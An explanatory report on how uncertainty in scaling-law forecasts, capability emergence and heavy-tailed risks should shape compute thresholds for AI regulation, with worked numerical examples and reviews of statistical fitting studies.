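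The two methods still disagree under squared error if overshoots and shortfalls are weighted unequally. Suppose a squared overshoot counts nineteen times as much as a squared shortfall. The best decision is then an expectile, which balances the average sizes of the two errors, whereas a quantile balances their probabilities. The 5% expectile of T is 26.20, or about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. This cap is higher than 25.85 because squaring gives more weight to large errors, such as forbidding several orders of magnitude of harmless training, but it is still well below the plug-in cap.

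### Curvature

So far, the dangerous capability has appeared all at once at T. Suppose instead that the chance of succeeding at a dangerous task rises smoothly with training compute. Let T now be the level at which a model succeeds half the time, and let the success rate at a given level c be

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(c − T)))

This is a logistic curve, which starts near zero, rises most steeply at T and levels off near 100%. The slope of 4, like the distribution of T, is illustrative. With this slope, a model half an order of magnitude below T succeeds about 12% of the time.

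The regulator is considering a cap of 10^26 FLOP and will accept a success rate of up to 5% for a model at the cap. Under the plug-in rule, it puts T = 27 into the formula and gets 1/(1 + e^4), or 1.8%, so the cap appears to be well within the tolerance. Averaging the success rate over the whole distribution of T instead gives about 11%, more than twice the tolerance.

Two values of T show where the difference comes from. If T is one standard deviation below its mean, at 26.3, a model at the cap succeeds 23.1% of the time. If T is one standard deviation above, at 27.7, the model succeeds 0.1% of the time. These two rates average 11.6%, even though the two values of T average exactly 27. The low T raises the success rate by 21 percentage points, while a high T can lower it by less than 2 because the rate at T = 27 is already close to zero. About half of the full distribution's 11% comes from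 the 8% of cases in which T is below the cap.

Jensen's inequality is the general rule behind this. If a curve bends upwards, the average of its values is at least as high as its value at the average input. If it bends downwards, the average is at most as high. The logistic curve bends upwards below a 50% success rate and downwards above it, so the effect changes direction. (The distribution of T reaches into both parts of the curve, but the part around the mean dominates in this example.)

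| Largest run (FLOP) | Success rate with T = 27 | Success rate averaged over T |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 1.8% | 11% |
| 10^27 | 50% | 50% |
| 10^28 | 98% | 89% |

Including uncertainty pulls the risk estimate towards 50%, so it can lower the estimate as well as raise it. At 10^28 FLOP, the plug-in rule gives the higher risk, because the full predictive distribution includes possible values of T high enough that even a very large model often fails. For a regulator concerned about low risks, the plug-in rule will still usually give an underestimate, since a tolerance of 5% falls on the part of the curve that bends upwards.

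The regulator can also work backwards from the tolerance to the cap. The plug-in rule gives a 5% success rate at 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Averaging over T gives 5% at 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a quarter as much. This difference does not depend on any judgement about how much worse one kind of error is than the other, because both calculations use the same tolerance.

### The mean probability of harm

The 11% is an average of widely different success rates, but for a single yes-or-no decision with a loss that is linear in the probability of harm, a regulator should be no more cautious about this uncertain 11% than about a known 11%. Suppose releasing a model trained with 10^26 FLOP brings a benefit of 1, and one person will try to use it for the dangerous task, causing a harm of 20 if the attempt succeeds. The expected harm is 20 times 0.114, or 2.3, which is more than the benefit, so the developer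 should not release the model. The decision would be the same if the success rate were known to be exactly 11.4%.

Only the mean matters here because the probability of an event is an average. Gneiting notes that it equals the expected value of a variable that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. So if the success rate depends on T, the probability of success is the average of the success rate over T, and for a given average, the spread of possible rates does not affect it.

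But that mean differs from the probability at the best-guess value of T, which is 1.8%. Using 1.8% gives an expected harm of only 0.36, so the developer releases the model. The developer needs the spread in T to calculate the right mean, but can then ignore the spread in the success rate. People who say that "only the expected probability matters" are correct about the decision, but they make an error if they calculate that probability from the best-fitting parameters alone.

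The mean success rate is no longer enough when the loss is not linear in the success rate. Suppose ten people each try the task independently, and the first success causes all the harm. If the success rate were known to be 11.4%, the chance of at least one success would be 70%. With T uncertain, it is only 35%, because the attempts tend to succeed or fail together, since all ten are likely to fail if T is high. The plug-in rule still underestimates the risk, at 17%, but treating the mean success rate as known overestimates it by even more. The correct method is to calculate the chance of at least one success for each value of T and then average the results.

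If every success caused a separate harm of the same size, the mean would again be enough. The expected number of successes is ten times 11.4%, whether or not the attempts tend to succeed together.

### Skew and heavy tails

A distribution with a long tail on one side can have a mean that is far from any likely outcome. *Certainty equivalence* gives an example in which the only options are −1 and +1 and the loss is the distance from the outcome. The outcome is −1 with 99% probability and 99 with 1% probability. The rare outcome pulls the mean up to zero, so the plug-in rule rates the two options equally. But the expected loss is 1 for −1 and 2.96 for +1, a ratio close to the limit of 3 for losses of this kind.

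Heavy tails can cause a different problem, even if the distribution is symmetric. The normal distribution makes extreme values of T very unlikely, but this assumes the standard deviation is known to be 0.7. If the regulator estimated it from just five past forecasting errors, the true value might be considerably larger, so the predictive distribution has to average over many possible values. With a standard prior that favours no particular scale, the result is a Student t-distribution, whose tails shrink much more slowly than those of a normal distribution.

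| Chance that danger begins below the cap | Cap with the spread known | Cap with the spread estimated | Difference in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25.85 | 25.59 | 1.8 times |
| 1% | 25.37 | 24.64 | 5.3 times |
| 0.1% | 24.84 | 22.87 | 92 times |

The best estimate is 27 in every case. Uncertainty about the spread makes a modest difference to the cap at a 5% tolerance, but lowers it by almost two orders of magnitude at 0.1%. This uncertainty also raises the chance that a run of 10^23 FLOP reaches the dangerous level from one in 180 million to about one in 900.

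Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, uses this mechanism to argue that catastrophes can dominate a cost-benefit analysis. He reasons that people learn about extreme events from a limited number of observations, almost none of which are extreme, so the data cannot rule out a wide spread. To illustrate, he assumes a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases eventually warms the planet by more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He calls these figures extremely crude and argues that this is a reason to take the tail more seriously.

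Weitzman's model measures welfare by consumption. The less people have, the more another unit is worth to them, and this value grows without limit as consumption falls towards zero. The average of this value is finite if the logarithm of consumption has a normal distribution with a known spread. If the spread is unknown, the logarithm follows a t-distribution instead, whose probabilities shrink more slowly than the value grows, so the average is infinite. This result, the "dismal theorem", means society would give up an unlimited amount today for one more certain unit of future consumption. To get a usable answer, Weitzman has to limit how bad a catastrophe can be, and the policy then depends heavily on that limit.

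A compute cap can have the same problem, because T is also a logarithm. Suppose harm is proportional to the ratio of permitted compute to dangerous compute. With the normal distribution and a cap of 27, the average ratio is 3.7. With the t-distribution, it is infinite at every cap, so the regulator cannot use expected harm to choose a cap.

The main reply, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), argues that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. One is that losing all consumption is infinitely bad, which implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision. Nordhaus considers this unrealistic. Another is that the uncertain quantity has no upper bound. He argues from ice-core records that warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide should be capped at about 12°C, and a bound of this kind removes the infinite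 result. He also objects to Weitzman's averaging of the upper 5% levels from 22 studies of warming, because the combined evidence is more precise than that average suggests if the studies are at least partly independent. A regulator that averaged the most pessimistic figures from several forecasts of T would make the same error.

Nordhaus also looked for heavy tails in falls in output per person across 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Severe falls were common, but he concluded that the tail was not heavy enough to produce an infinite loss unless people were more averse to risk than they usually appear to be. This evidence is weaker than his other arguments because the tail was heavier for the very worst falls than for the whole sample, and because a record of national disasters contains no example of the global catastrophe at issue.

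The objections show that the expected loss need not be infinite, but it is still sensitive to the tail. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was much more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details, and Nordhaus agreed that tail events sometimes matter enormously. Nordhaus suggests repeating the analysis with rarer and rarer events included to see whether the best decision stops changing much. His example is a rule for how far buildings must be from an earthquake fault. If planning for a once-in-1,000-years earthquake gives nearly the same rule as planning for a once-in-100-years earthquake, the tail is unimportant. If the required distance keeps growing as rarer earthquakes are included, there may be no best rule.

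The result of this check for a compute cap depends on the loss function. The quantile rule depends only on how much probability lies below the cap, not on how far below, so moving the lowest 1% of the distribution from 24 to 14 would leave the 5% quantile unchanged, but a loss proportional to the compute ratio would change enormously. The regulator can limit the tail by showing that existing models lack the capability. If thorough tests showed this for models trained with 10^25 FLOP, T could not be below 25, and the 0.1% quantile in the table would rise from 22.87 to just above 25. This bound could be wrong if the tests missed the capability.

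### Forecasts further from the data

Errors in a fitted curve matter more the further a forecast extends beyond the data, but a point prediction looks equally certain whether it is one or three orders of magnitude past the largest tested model.

Suppose the largest tested model used 10^25 FLOP and the standard deviation of T grows by 0.35 for every order of magnitude between that model and the best estimate of T. A best estimate of 27 then has a standard deviation of 0.7, as in the running example.

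| Best estimate of T | Standard deviation | 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.35 | 25.42 |
| 27 | 0.70 | 25.85 |
| 28 | 1.05 | 26.27 |

When the best estimate rises by one order of magnitude, the cap rises by only 0.42 orders of magnitude, because the margin for error also grows. Under the plug-in rule, the cap would rise by the full order of magnitude. A fixed margin of 1.15 below the best estimate is correct when the estimate is 27, but it would be too strict at 26 and too permissive at 28.

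If the standard deviation grew by more than 0.61 per order of magnitude, the 5% quantile would be below 25 however high the best estimate was. The regulator would then have no basis for permitting runs larger than those already tested, even if it expected the capability to appear only at 10^30 FLOP. It would need a more precise forecast, or evidence that existing models were safely below the dangerous level.

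### Irreversible steps

Uncertainty can also justify waiting when a decision is hard to reverse. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish the weights of a model that has a 10% chance of being dangerous. The weights are the numbers anyone would need to run the model, and once other people have copies, the developer can't take them back. If the model is harmless, publishing brings a benefit of 10 this year and 90 in later years. If it is dangerous, publishing at any time causes a net loss of 500.

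Publishing now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40, which is better than never publishing. Suppose a study will show within a year whether the model is dangerous. The developer can give up this year's benefit, wait for the result and publish only if the model is harmless. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81, about twice as much as publishing now. A developer that follows the plug-in rule treats the model as certainly harmless, so it expects a value of 100 from publishing now and has no reason to wait.

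The OECD defines quasi-option value, a term from economics, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in the same year, introduced the idea for decisions such as whether to develop a natural area. In the example, waiting without a study would be worth 31, because the developer would publish a year late and run the same risk. The study raises the value of waiting to 81, so the quasi-option value is 50.

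This differs from the value of the study to the decision as a whole. Without the study, the developer would publish immediately and expect 40, so access to the study is worth 81 − 40 = 41. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguishes these two quantities. He also finds that some conclusions about option value need modifying when the choice is a matter of degree, as it is for a cap. A regulator does not have to choose between full permission and a complete ban, because it can raise a cap by half an order of magnitude and keep the option of raising it further.

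The case for waiting depends on the release being irreversible. If the developer offered the model through its own servers, it could withdraw the model after a year, and a dangerous model might cause a loss of only 50 before then. Releasing now would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85, slightly more than waiting for the study.

Waiting also has to produce information. If training larger models is the only way to find out where danger begins, the regulator learns nothing about T from a pause in training, although the pause may give other researchers time to improve their tests. The cautious option can also have irreversible costs. The OECD gives the example of investment in equipment with only one use, such as fishing fleets. A rule that required developers to build specialised secure data centres would commit them to spending they could not recover if the danger turned out to be remote.

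## Uncertainty in extrapolating the training-loss curve

The running example uses an assumed standard deviation of 0.7 for T. A real regulator would have to estimate this figure by combining several sources of uncertainty, including uncertainty about the scaling law. Developers usually publish only one set of constants, which hides how much the forecast depends on how they fitted the curve.

### Fitting the curve

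The standard fitting procedure comes from Hoffmann and colleagues. For any candidate values of E, A, B, α and β, the formula predicts a training loss for each completed run. Let z be the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual values, which for small errors is close to the percentage error. The procedure scores each run with the Huber loss:

H(z) = z²/2 if |z| ≤ δ, and δ(|z| − δ/2) otherwise

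With δ set to 0.001, errors above 0.1% count roughly in proportion to their size, so an error of 10% counts about ten times as much as an error of 1%. Squaring the errors would make it count a hundred times as much, giving a single failed run more influence on the curve. The fitting error is the average score over all runs, and the best constants minimise it.

No formula gives these constants directly, so a program starts from a guess and adjusts them step by step until the fitting error stops falling. The result can depend on the initial guess, so the program repeats the search from a grid of starting points and keeps the result with the lowest fitting error. Besiroglu and colleagues describe a grid of 4,500 starting points.

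*Skaling* calls fitting the training-loss curve surprisingly fragile. The fitting error changes so little across wide ranges of parameter values that the fitting program often stops too early, and the loss floor, E, is especially hard to estimate. *Skaling* also found that two carefully configured search methods reached equally good fits, so careful configuration can make the search itself reliable.

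The data may still fail to determine the constants. *Predict before you train* (2026) used the standard procedure on models for particle physics and estimated a floor close to zero, although the task's true floor must be positive. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026), a formula's seven constants were nearly impossible to determine from 100 runs in a single direct fit, because different combinations gave similar predictions over the observed range. The researchers used the structure of their experiments to stabilise the fit.

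### Inverting a flat curve

Setting a compute limit requires using the scaling law in reverse, to calculate the compute needed to reach a given training loss. The curve is nearly flat at large scales, so a small error in the training loss produces a large error in the compute estimate.

The constants from Besiroglu and colleagues give a training loss of 1.859 for a run of 10^27 FLOP with twenty tokens per parameter. If the true target is 1% higher, at 1.877, the curve reaches it at 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. If the target is 1% lower, at 1.840, the curve reaches it at 2.8 × 10^28 FLOP. An uncertainty of 1% either way in the training loss therefore corresponds to a 220-fold range in compute.

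| Compute (FLOP) | Predicted training loss | Compute range for ±1% in training loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 2.032 | 6.0 × 10^22 to 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.9 |
| 10^25 | 1.912 | 3.6 × 10^24 to 3.6 × 10^25 | 10 |
| 10^27 | 1.859 | 1.3 × 10^26 to 2.8 × 10^28 | 220 |

The size of this effect follows from the slope of the curve. If the part of the training loss above the floor shrinks as compute to the power −γ, a small error ΔL in the training loss changes the natural logarithm of the compute by about

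ΔL / [γ(L − E)]

For this curve, γ is about 0.178. The gap L − E falls from 0.215 at 10^23 FLOP to 0.042 at 10^27 FLOP, so the same error in training loss shifts the compute about five times as far on a logarithmic scale at 10^27 FLOP as at 10^23 FLOP.

The gap of 0.042 is also not much larger than the standard error of 0.03 on E. If the true floor were above the target, no amount of compute would reach it.

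The range is also lopsided. At 10^27 FLOP, a 1% error in training loss can lower the compute by a factor of 8 or raise it by a factor of 28. A symmetric error in the loss therefore gives a skewed distribution for the logarithm of compute, with the longer tail on the high side. The normal distribution in the running example does not include this skew.

### The Chinchilla re-analysis

Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent relating the best model size to training compute. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the data without five outliers and estimated the exponent at 0.513, outside the published interval, with a standard error of 0.018. They calculated that an interval that narrow would need about 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann and colleagues had probably used fewer than 500.

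The original interval came from bootstrapping, in which researchers draw many random samples from their own data, refit the curve to each and measure how much the constants vary. One of the original paper's lead authors later explained that the program had averaged the Huber loss over the runs instead of adding it up, which made the values so small that the search for the best fit stopped early. The constants therefore barely moved from their starting values during the bootstrap, and the refits all looked alike. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* reproduced the narrow interval by starting every refit from the finished fit, which it describes as a common shortcut.

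The early stop affected the central estimates too. The original constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for Chinchilla. The refit gives about 20, in line with the original paper's two other methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also concludes that the original advice on balancing model size and data is robust.

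The mistake would have affected a compute limit far more than it affected that advice. At twenty tokens per parameter, the predicted training loss reaches 1.859 at about 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP with the original constants and at 10^27 FLOP, about 210 times as much, with the refitted ones. A regulator relying on the original interval would not have known that the estimate could change this much.

### Fits that are almost as good

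Fixing the search does not remove the ambiguity. Mlodozeniec and Frei ask how different two curves can be if both fit the data almost as well as possible. Statisticians call the existence of such competing models the Rashomon effect. Repeating the usual search cannot measure this effect reliably, because it may miss some of these models.

The method divides the space of possible constants into boxes and calculates a lower bound on the fitting error of the curves in each box. Suppose a run had a training loss of 2.50, and the curves in one box predict values between 2.60 and 2.90. Every curve in that box misses the run by at least 0.10. Combining these minimum errors over all the runs gives the lower bound for the box. If the bound is higher than the error of the best fit found so far, the method discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box in two and repeats the calculation. The search ends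 when no remaining box could improve on the best fit by more than a chosen tolerance.

This only works if the extreme predictions are easy to find. Mlodozeniec and Frei rewrite the formula so that raising any constant never lowers the prediction for any run in the data. For example, they replace the exponent α with e^(−α) because a larger exponent would lower the predictions. The highest and lowest predictions in a box then come from two opposite corners.

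A variant of the search bounds the forecasts. It starts with the boxes that have the highest possible prediction for the large run, discards those that cannot contain a near-best fit, and stops when the box with the highest remaining prediction contains only near-best fits, allowing a small extra tolerance. A matching search finds the lowest prediction. Together, the two searches give a band guaranteed to contain the forecast of every near-best fit whose constants lie within the region searched.

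The 75-fold gap in their synthetic example arose from ten runs between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP. The data followed a power law whose exponent changed from 0.47 to 0.33 partway through, with 2% random noise added. They then fitted an ordinary curve with a floor and a single exponent. Starting the search in two places gave two fits whose errors differed by less than 0.12%, and the better fit's error was certified to be within 0.02% of the lowest possible. At 3 × 10^23 FLOP, 300 times the largest run in the data, the predicted training loss ranged from 0.120 to 0.239 across all fits within 1% of the optimum.

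The rule that generated the data gives a training loss of about 0.045 at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, well below that band of near-best forecasts. The fitted formula cannot represent a change of exponent, so the flattening in the data appears in the fit as an approach to a floor. The true curve reaches a loss of 0.120 with about a nineteenth of the compute that the most optimistic near-best fit requires. If a dangerous capability depended on reaching that loss, even a regulator that planned for the lower edge of the band would set the compute limit too high.

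Mlodozeniec and Frei also examined four published datasets: 123 runs from the Chinchilla study, 133 from Meta's work on Llama 3, 149 from Apple, and 81 from Delphi, an open collection of models built to study scaling. They fitted the five-constant formula to each in the standard way, with 3,125 starting points, then searched for other curves that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the compute needed to reach a given training loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the most and least optimistic of these curves.

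Some of that range comes from poor searching rather than real ambiguity in the data. The standard fits had fitting errors 2% to 180% above the minimum, so many curves can beat the standard fit without being close to the best. Denser grids of starting points generally narrowed the range. But the extreme curves came from a local search that may have missed more extreme ones, so the full range of curves at least as good as the standard fit could be wider than the one found, but not narrower. Computing a guaranteed band for a formula with five constants would have taken too much computation at the required tolerance.

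Because this band carries no probabilities, a regulator cannot use it to find a 5% quantile or calculate an expected loss. The regulator could plan for the worst edge of the band, but that is a different decision rule. The band's width also depends on the tolerance the analyst chooses. A tolerance of 1% is strict for ten runs. If the errors were normal and the analyst had used least squares, a 95% confidence region for three constants would include curves with a squared error up to about 2.9 times the minimum. The band also doesn't cover random variation between runs.

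### Forecasts checked against large runs

The chosen forecast can be accurate even when the near-best fits span a wide range. Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description of one of the Delphi models, reports a forecast that the team registered before training its largest model. The forecast used runs with 300 times less compute and predicted the final training loss at 10^23 FLOP to within 0.2%. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, a 0.2% error in loss at 10^27 FLOP would correspond to a factor of only about 1.7 in compute.

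Delphi is also one of the four datasets in which Mlodozeniec and Frei found at least a 14-fold range, measured at almost the same distance beyond the data. Curves that fit the small runs could therefore have given much worse forecasts than the team's. Any curve that misses the large run's result can now be ruled out. Still, one success under one carefully controlled training method is weak evidence about how often such forecasts succeed.

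Results elsewhere are more mixed. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, fitted several formulas to runs that used less compute and predicted the loss of roughly the tenth that used the most. On five published collections of language models, the typical error of the additive Chinchilla formula ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, even though these forecasts stayed within the range of existing experiments. The error on the Chinchilla data was 2.3%, which is equivalent to a factor of about two in compute at the scale of the largest runs there.

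The formula did particularly badly on a collection in which models saw the same text repeatedly, with an error of 9.3%. It counts a repeated token as new, so it cannot represent a model that begins to memorise its data. Bryant and Liu's proposed formula separates unique data from total data and had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 comparisons across language and other fields. They also recommend using conformal prediction to attach an uncertainty interval to any fitted formula. This method sets the interval's width from errors on runs left out of the fit. The interval is reliable only if errors on the future run resemble the earlier ones, which is doubtful when the future run is much larger.

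*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that scaling laws hold even for models with a few million parameters if researchers tune the training carefully, but that extrapolation still requires care.

### A predictive distribution from synthetic curves

A Bayesian forecast gives probabilities, which a band of near-best fits does not. The analyst assigns prior probabilities to possible curves before seeing any data, then updates them using the completed runs. The forecast for a larger run averages over these curves, weighting each by its updated probability.

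Researchers usually compute the predictive distribution with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples many sets of the curve's constants in proportion to their probability. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, instead trained a neural network to produce the forecast directly. They generated 1.6 million synthetic curves from their prior and split each at some point. The network took the earlier part of each curve and assigned probabilities to 1,000 ranges of possible values for each later point. They trained it to give high probability to the values that actually followed. With enough training, its output should approach the predictive distribution that the prior and the observed points imply.

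This approach is useful because the prior can be anything a computer can generate. Lee and colleagues used three kinds of curve. Some fall smoothly. Others keep falling but change shape at one to three randomly placed breaks. The rest fall, rise and fall again, a pattern called double descent that researchers have observed in some real models. For the falling parts, the program randomly chooses between two formulas related to the power law. It also randomly draws the constants, the height of each part and the amount of noise.

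The network was compared with five formulas fitted as point predictions and with sampling versions of the same formulas. The table gives the best competing result in each group. Log error is the typical difference between the logarithms of the forecast and the outcome, so 0.03 is an error of about 3%. Log-likelihood is higher when a method assigns more probability to the actual outcome.

| Real curves | Log error, best point method | Log error, network | Log-likelihood, best sampling method | Log-likelihood, network |
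|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 image-classification curves | 0.041 | 0.028 | 3.02 | 3.33 |
| 44 language curves | 0.022 | 0.019 | 2.53 | 2.77 |
| 192 curves from large language models | 0.041 | 0.027 | 2.73 | 2.79 |
| 16 double-descent curves | 0.047 | 0.034 | 1.25 | 2.57 |

The network gave the best average in every row. Its advantage was largest on double descent, where it assigned the actual outcomes about 3.7 times as much probability density as the best sampling method. On the language-model curves, the gain in log-likelihood was small, and an earlier network designed for learning curves did slightly better, at 2.80. Lee and colleagues adjusted their prior by hand until its curves looked like real ones from several fields, which may make the tests somewhat easier than forecasting an unfamiliar kind of curve. Most of the real curves track performance as training data grows, so the results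 do not directly test forecasts at the compute levels a cap would cover.

A regulator using the quantile rule needs probabilities that match observed frequencies. Lee and colleagues measured this calibration by the average squared gap between the two. The network scored better than the sampling methods on three of the four groups. On the image curves, the best sampling method had a lower error (0.038 against 0.051), though its results varied widely between repeated runs. The network's errors ranged from 0.051 to 0.115, which, taken at face value, correspond to typical gaps of 23 to 34 percentage points. With gaps that large, a regulator could not rely on a stated 5% chance to mean 5%, even where the network beat the other methods.

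The network was also trained on synthetic curves that almost never included a later break when the visible part ended in a fall. This assumption matters a great deal for setting limits. Lee and colleagues chose it deliberately, arguing that almost anything could happen after an unforeseen break, so allowing for one would make the forecasts excessively uncertain and less accurate. As a result, in one of their double-descent examples, where the network was given only the first fall, it failed to predict the rise that followed.

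Training loss normally falls as compute grows, so this is the situation a regulator would face. The network's distribution is then best read as a forecast that assumes no break, and the regulator has to account for a possible break separately. Suppose the distribution implies a 5% chance that danger begins below the cap. The regulator thinks there is a 10% chance of a break that makes training loss fall faster, which would raise the chance of danger below the cap to 40%. The combined chance is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40%, or 8.5%. Completed runs provide little evidence about the 10%, so that estimate has to come mainly from judgement or from the record of past breaks.

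To get a distribution for compute, the regulator should invert each plausible curve separately, not just the average curve. Suppose there are five equally plausible curves. Four reach a target training loss at 10^26, 10^26.5, 10^27 and 10^28.5 FLOP, and the fifth never does because its floor is above the target. The mean compute is infinite, but the median is 10^27 FLOP and low quantiles are also finite. A cap based on one of these quantiles can therefore account for curves that never reach the target. The target is also uncertain, because it depends on what a model with that training loss can do.

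## From training compute to capability and harm

Abilities are harder to predict than training loss, and the harm that follows from them is harder still.

### Smooth losses and sudden abilities

Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model has to get every one right. As models improve, the success rate on a single step might rise smoothly from 80% to 90%, 95% and 99%. The success rate on the whole task is the single-step rate raised to the 20th power, which goes from 1% to 12%, 36% and 82%. A test that counts only complete successes would show a success rate near zero for the early models and then a rapid rise.

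In 2022, researchers called abilities "emergent" if they seemed to appear suddenly in larger models. Later work showed that the choice of metric can exaggerate or soften these jumps. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) argues that better metrics have not solved the forecasting problem, because performance changes differently across tasks as models grow. It improves steadily on some tasks, levels off on others, and on a few declines or dips before improving.

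Recent cyber tests show how much a pass-or-fail score can hide. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* collects results from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network:

| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

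Recording only complete attacks would have shown no difference between the first two models, although the second got considerably further. Counting steps gives earlier warning, but it doesn't determine when models begin to complete attacks or how often they succeed. The last two models completed the same average number of steps but had different completion rates, though with ten attempts each the difference could be chance.

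### What training compute leaves out

The usual way to get from loss to ability is to fit an S-shaped curve for each task:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

L is the model's average loss on text held back from training, and the four constants set the height, steepness and position of the curve. Hu and colleagues tested this method on 66 tasks and gave it the true future loss, so any error came from predicting accuracy from loss. The average error was 3.56 percentage points, but accuracy on some tasks hardly varied, which made it easy to predict. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the curve's error was 3.6 points, and always guessing the average accuracy of earlier models would have given an error of 3.9. The curve's error roughly quadrupled when Hu and colleagues moved from new runs of familiar models to unfamiliar model families.

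A model family is a group of models with similar training data, methods and design. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compares predictions with and without family differences on 12 benchmarks, or standard tests. A formula based on training compute alone missed the scores of held-out models by 14 percentage points on average. Giving each family its own starting level reduced the error to 5 points. A regulator setting a cap in advance can't make that correction for a family that doesn't exist yet, so its forecasts are likely to be closer in accuracy to those of the compute-only formula.

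After the main training run, developers often train a model further to follow instructions, solve problems or work in a particular field. This stage, called post-training, also changes what the model can do. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares models before and after post-training. The original models were already close to the best post-trained results at similar compute on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, but well below them on difficult mathematics and instruction following. A forecast based on models that have not been post-trained, or not for the task in question, could therefore be roughly right about knowledge but far too low for reasoning.

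A model's performance also depends on how much computation it uses while working on a task, which training thresholds don't count. In the simulated network attack, performance rose by up to 59% when evaluators increased the token budget from 10 million to 100 million, with no sign of levelling off.

### Intervals for benchmark scores

Most forecasts of benchmark scores are point predictions. Cai and colleagues instead produce 95% prediction intervals, using data on 285 models from 170 families. Their method assumes that a few hidden skills determine the scores on all 12 benchmarks, and they settled on four: mathematics, instruction following, common-sense reasoning and logical reasoning.

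A model's level in each skill is

θ = α + β₀ log s + β₁ log t + β₂ (log s)(log t)

where s is the number of parameters and t the number of training tokens. The family's starting level is α, and the β constants are the same for every family. Each benchmark draws on the skills in its own proportions, and a weighted sum of the skills plus a constant gives a number η. The expected score is then

μ = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(−η))

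where γ is the score from guessing, such as 25% on a test with four choices. The actual score varies around μ with variance μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ). A high φ means that scores stay close to the expected value.

To build an interval for an untested model, the program draws plausible values of the constants, draws a plausible starting level for the family given its other models, and then draws a score. It repeats this many times and keeps the middle 95% of the scores. The interval therefore includes uncertainty about the constants and the family's starting level, as well as the scatter of individual scores.

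Cai and colleagues tested the method on about ten models, including Qwen-2-72B and Llama-3-70B, after fitting it to data that included smaller models from the same families. They report that nearly all the intervals contained the actual scores but give no percentage, and so few test models could not distinguish 95% coverage from 88%. They also report coverage from simulations, but only for the method's constants, not for future scores. In the simulations, nominal 95% intervals for the β constants contained the true value 91% to 100% of the time, while coverage for some other constants fell as low as 53%.

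The intervals were narrow on most benchmarks but wide on GPQA, which asks graduate-level science questions, and MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning about a story. Scores on both rise unevenly with model size.

To find out where the width came from, Cai and colleagues fixed the constants and the family's starting level at their average estimates and drew scores again. Most of the width remained, so most of it came from scatter between individual models rather than estimation error. For example, if the expected score is 50% and φ is 20 (an invented value), the 95% interval would run from 29% to 71% even if the regulator knew every constant exactly. Collecting more data of the same kind would hardly narrow it. Some of the scatter may be predictable from factors the formula omits, such as training data quality, so better descriptions of each model could help.

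The same compute also affects the skills differently. Mathematics depended more on the amount of training data, and common-sense reasoning more on model size. With a budget of 4 × 10^21 FLOP, the best model size under the fitted formula is 70 million parameters for mathematics and 4.5 billion for common-sense reasoning. Both sizes lie at the edge of the range the method allowed, so the exact figures mean little. The two models would still count as equal under a FLOP cap because they would use the same amount of compute.

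### The upper edge of performance

A compute cap permits every model below it, including the one whose developer uses the compute most effectively. The average score at the cap is therefore the wrong quantity to compare with a dangerous capability level. If the average model at the cap is safe but one in fifty is dangerous, the cap still allows dangerous models.

The most capable models can become dangerous at much lower training compute than the average model. Suppose the average score on a test of dangerous ability rises by 20 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute and reaches the level considered dangerous at 10^27 FLOP. If the scores of models trained with the same compute are normally distributed around the average with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top 2% score at least 20.5 points above it. These models reach the dangerous level at just under 10^26 FLOP, about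 a tenth of the compute at which the average does.

Zhang and colleagues estimate this upper edge directly. They collected scores on six benchmarks for about 7,000 versions of language models, most of them post-trained. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the 98% quantile of scores at each level of training compute. The fit penalises the curve 49 times as heavily for being a point too low as for being a point too high. This ratio gives the 98% quantile (49/50) by the same arithmetic that gave the quantile for the cap. At 10^24 FLOP, the fitted scores are 83% for instruction following, 54% for hard mathematics problems and 42% for GPQA.

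They also checked how long a curve stays valid. They split the models on a public leaderboard into four periods, one up to June 2024 and three later quarters, then fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. An error of two points is still large for a regulator, because the curve is supposed to leave only 2% of models above it and the true share could be anywhere from zero to 4%. The error averaged 2.2 points over all six benchmarks, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

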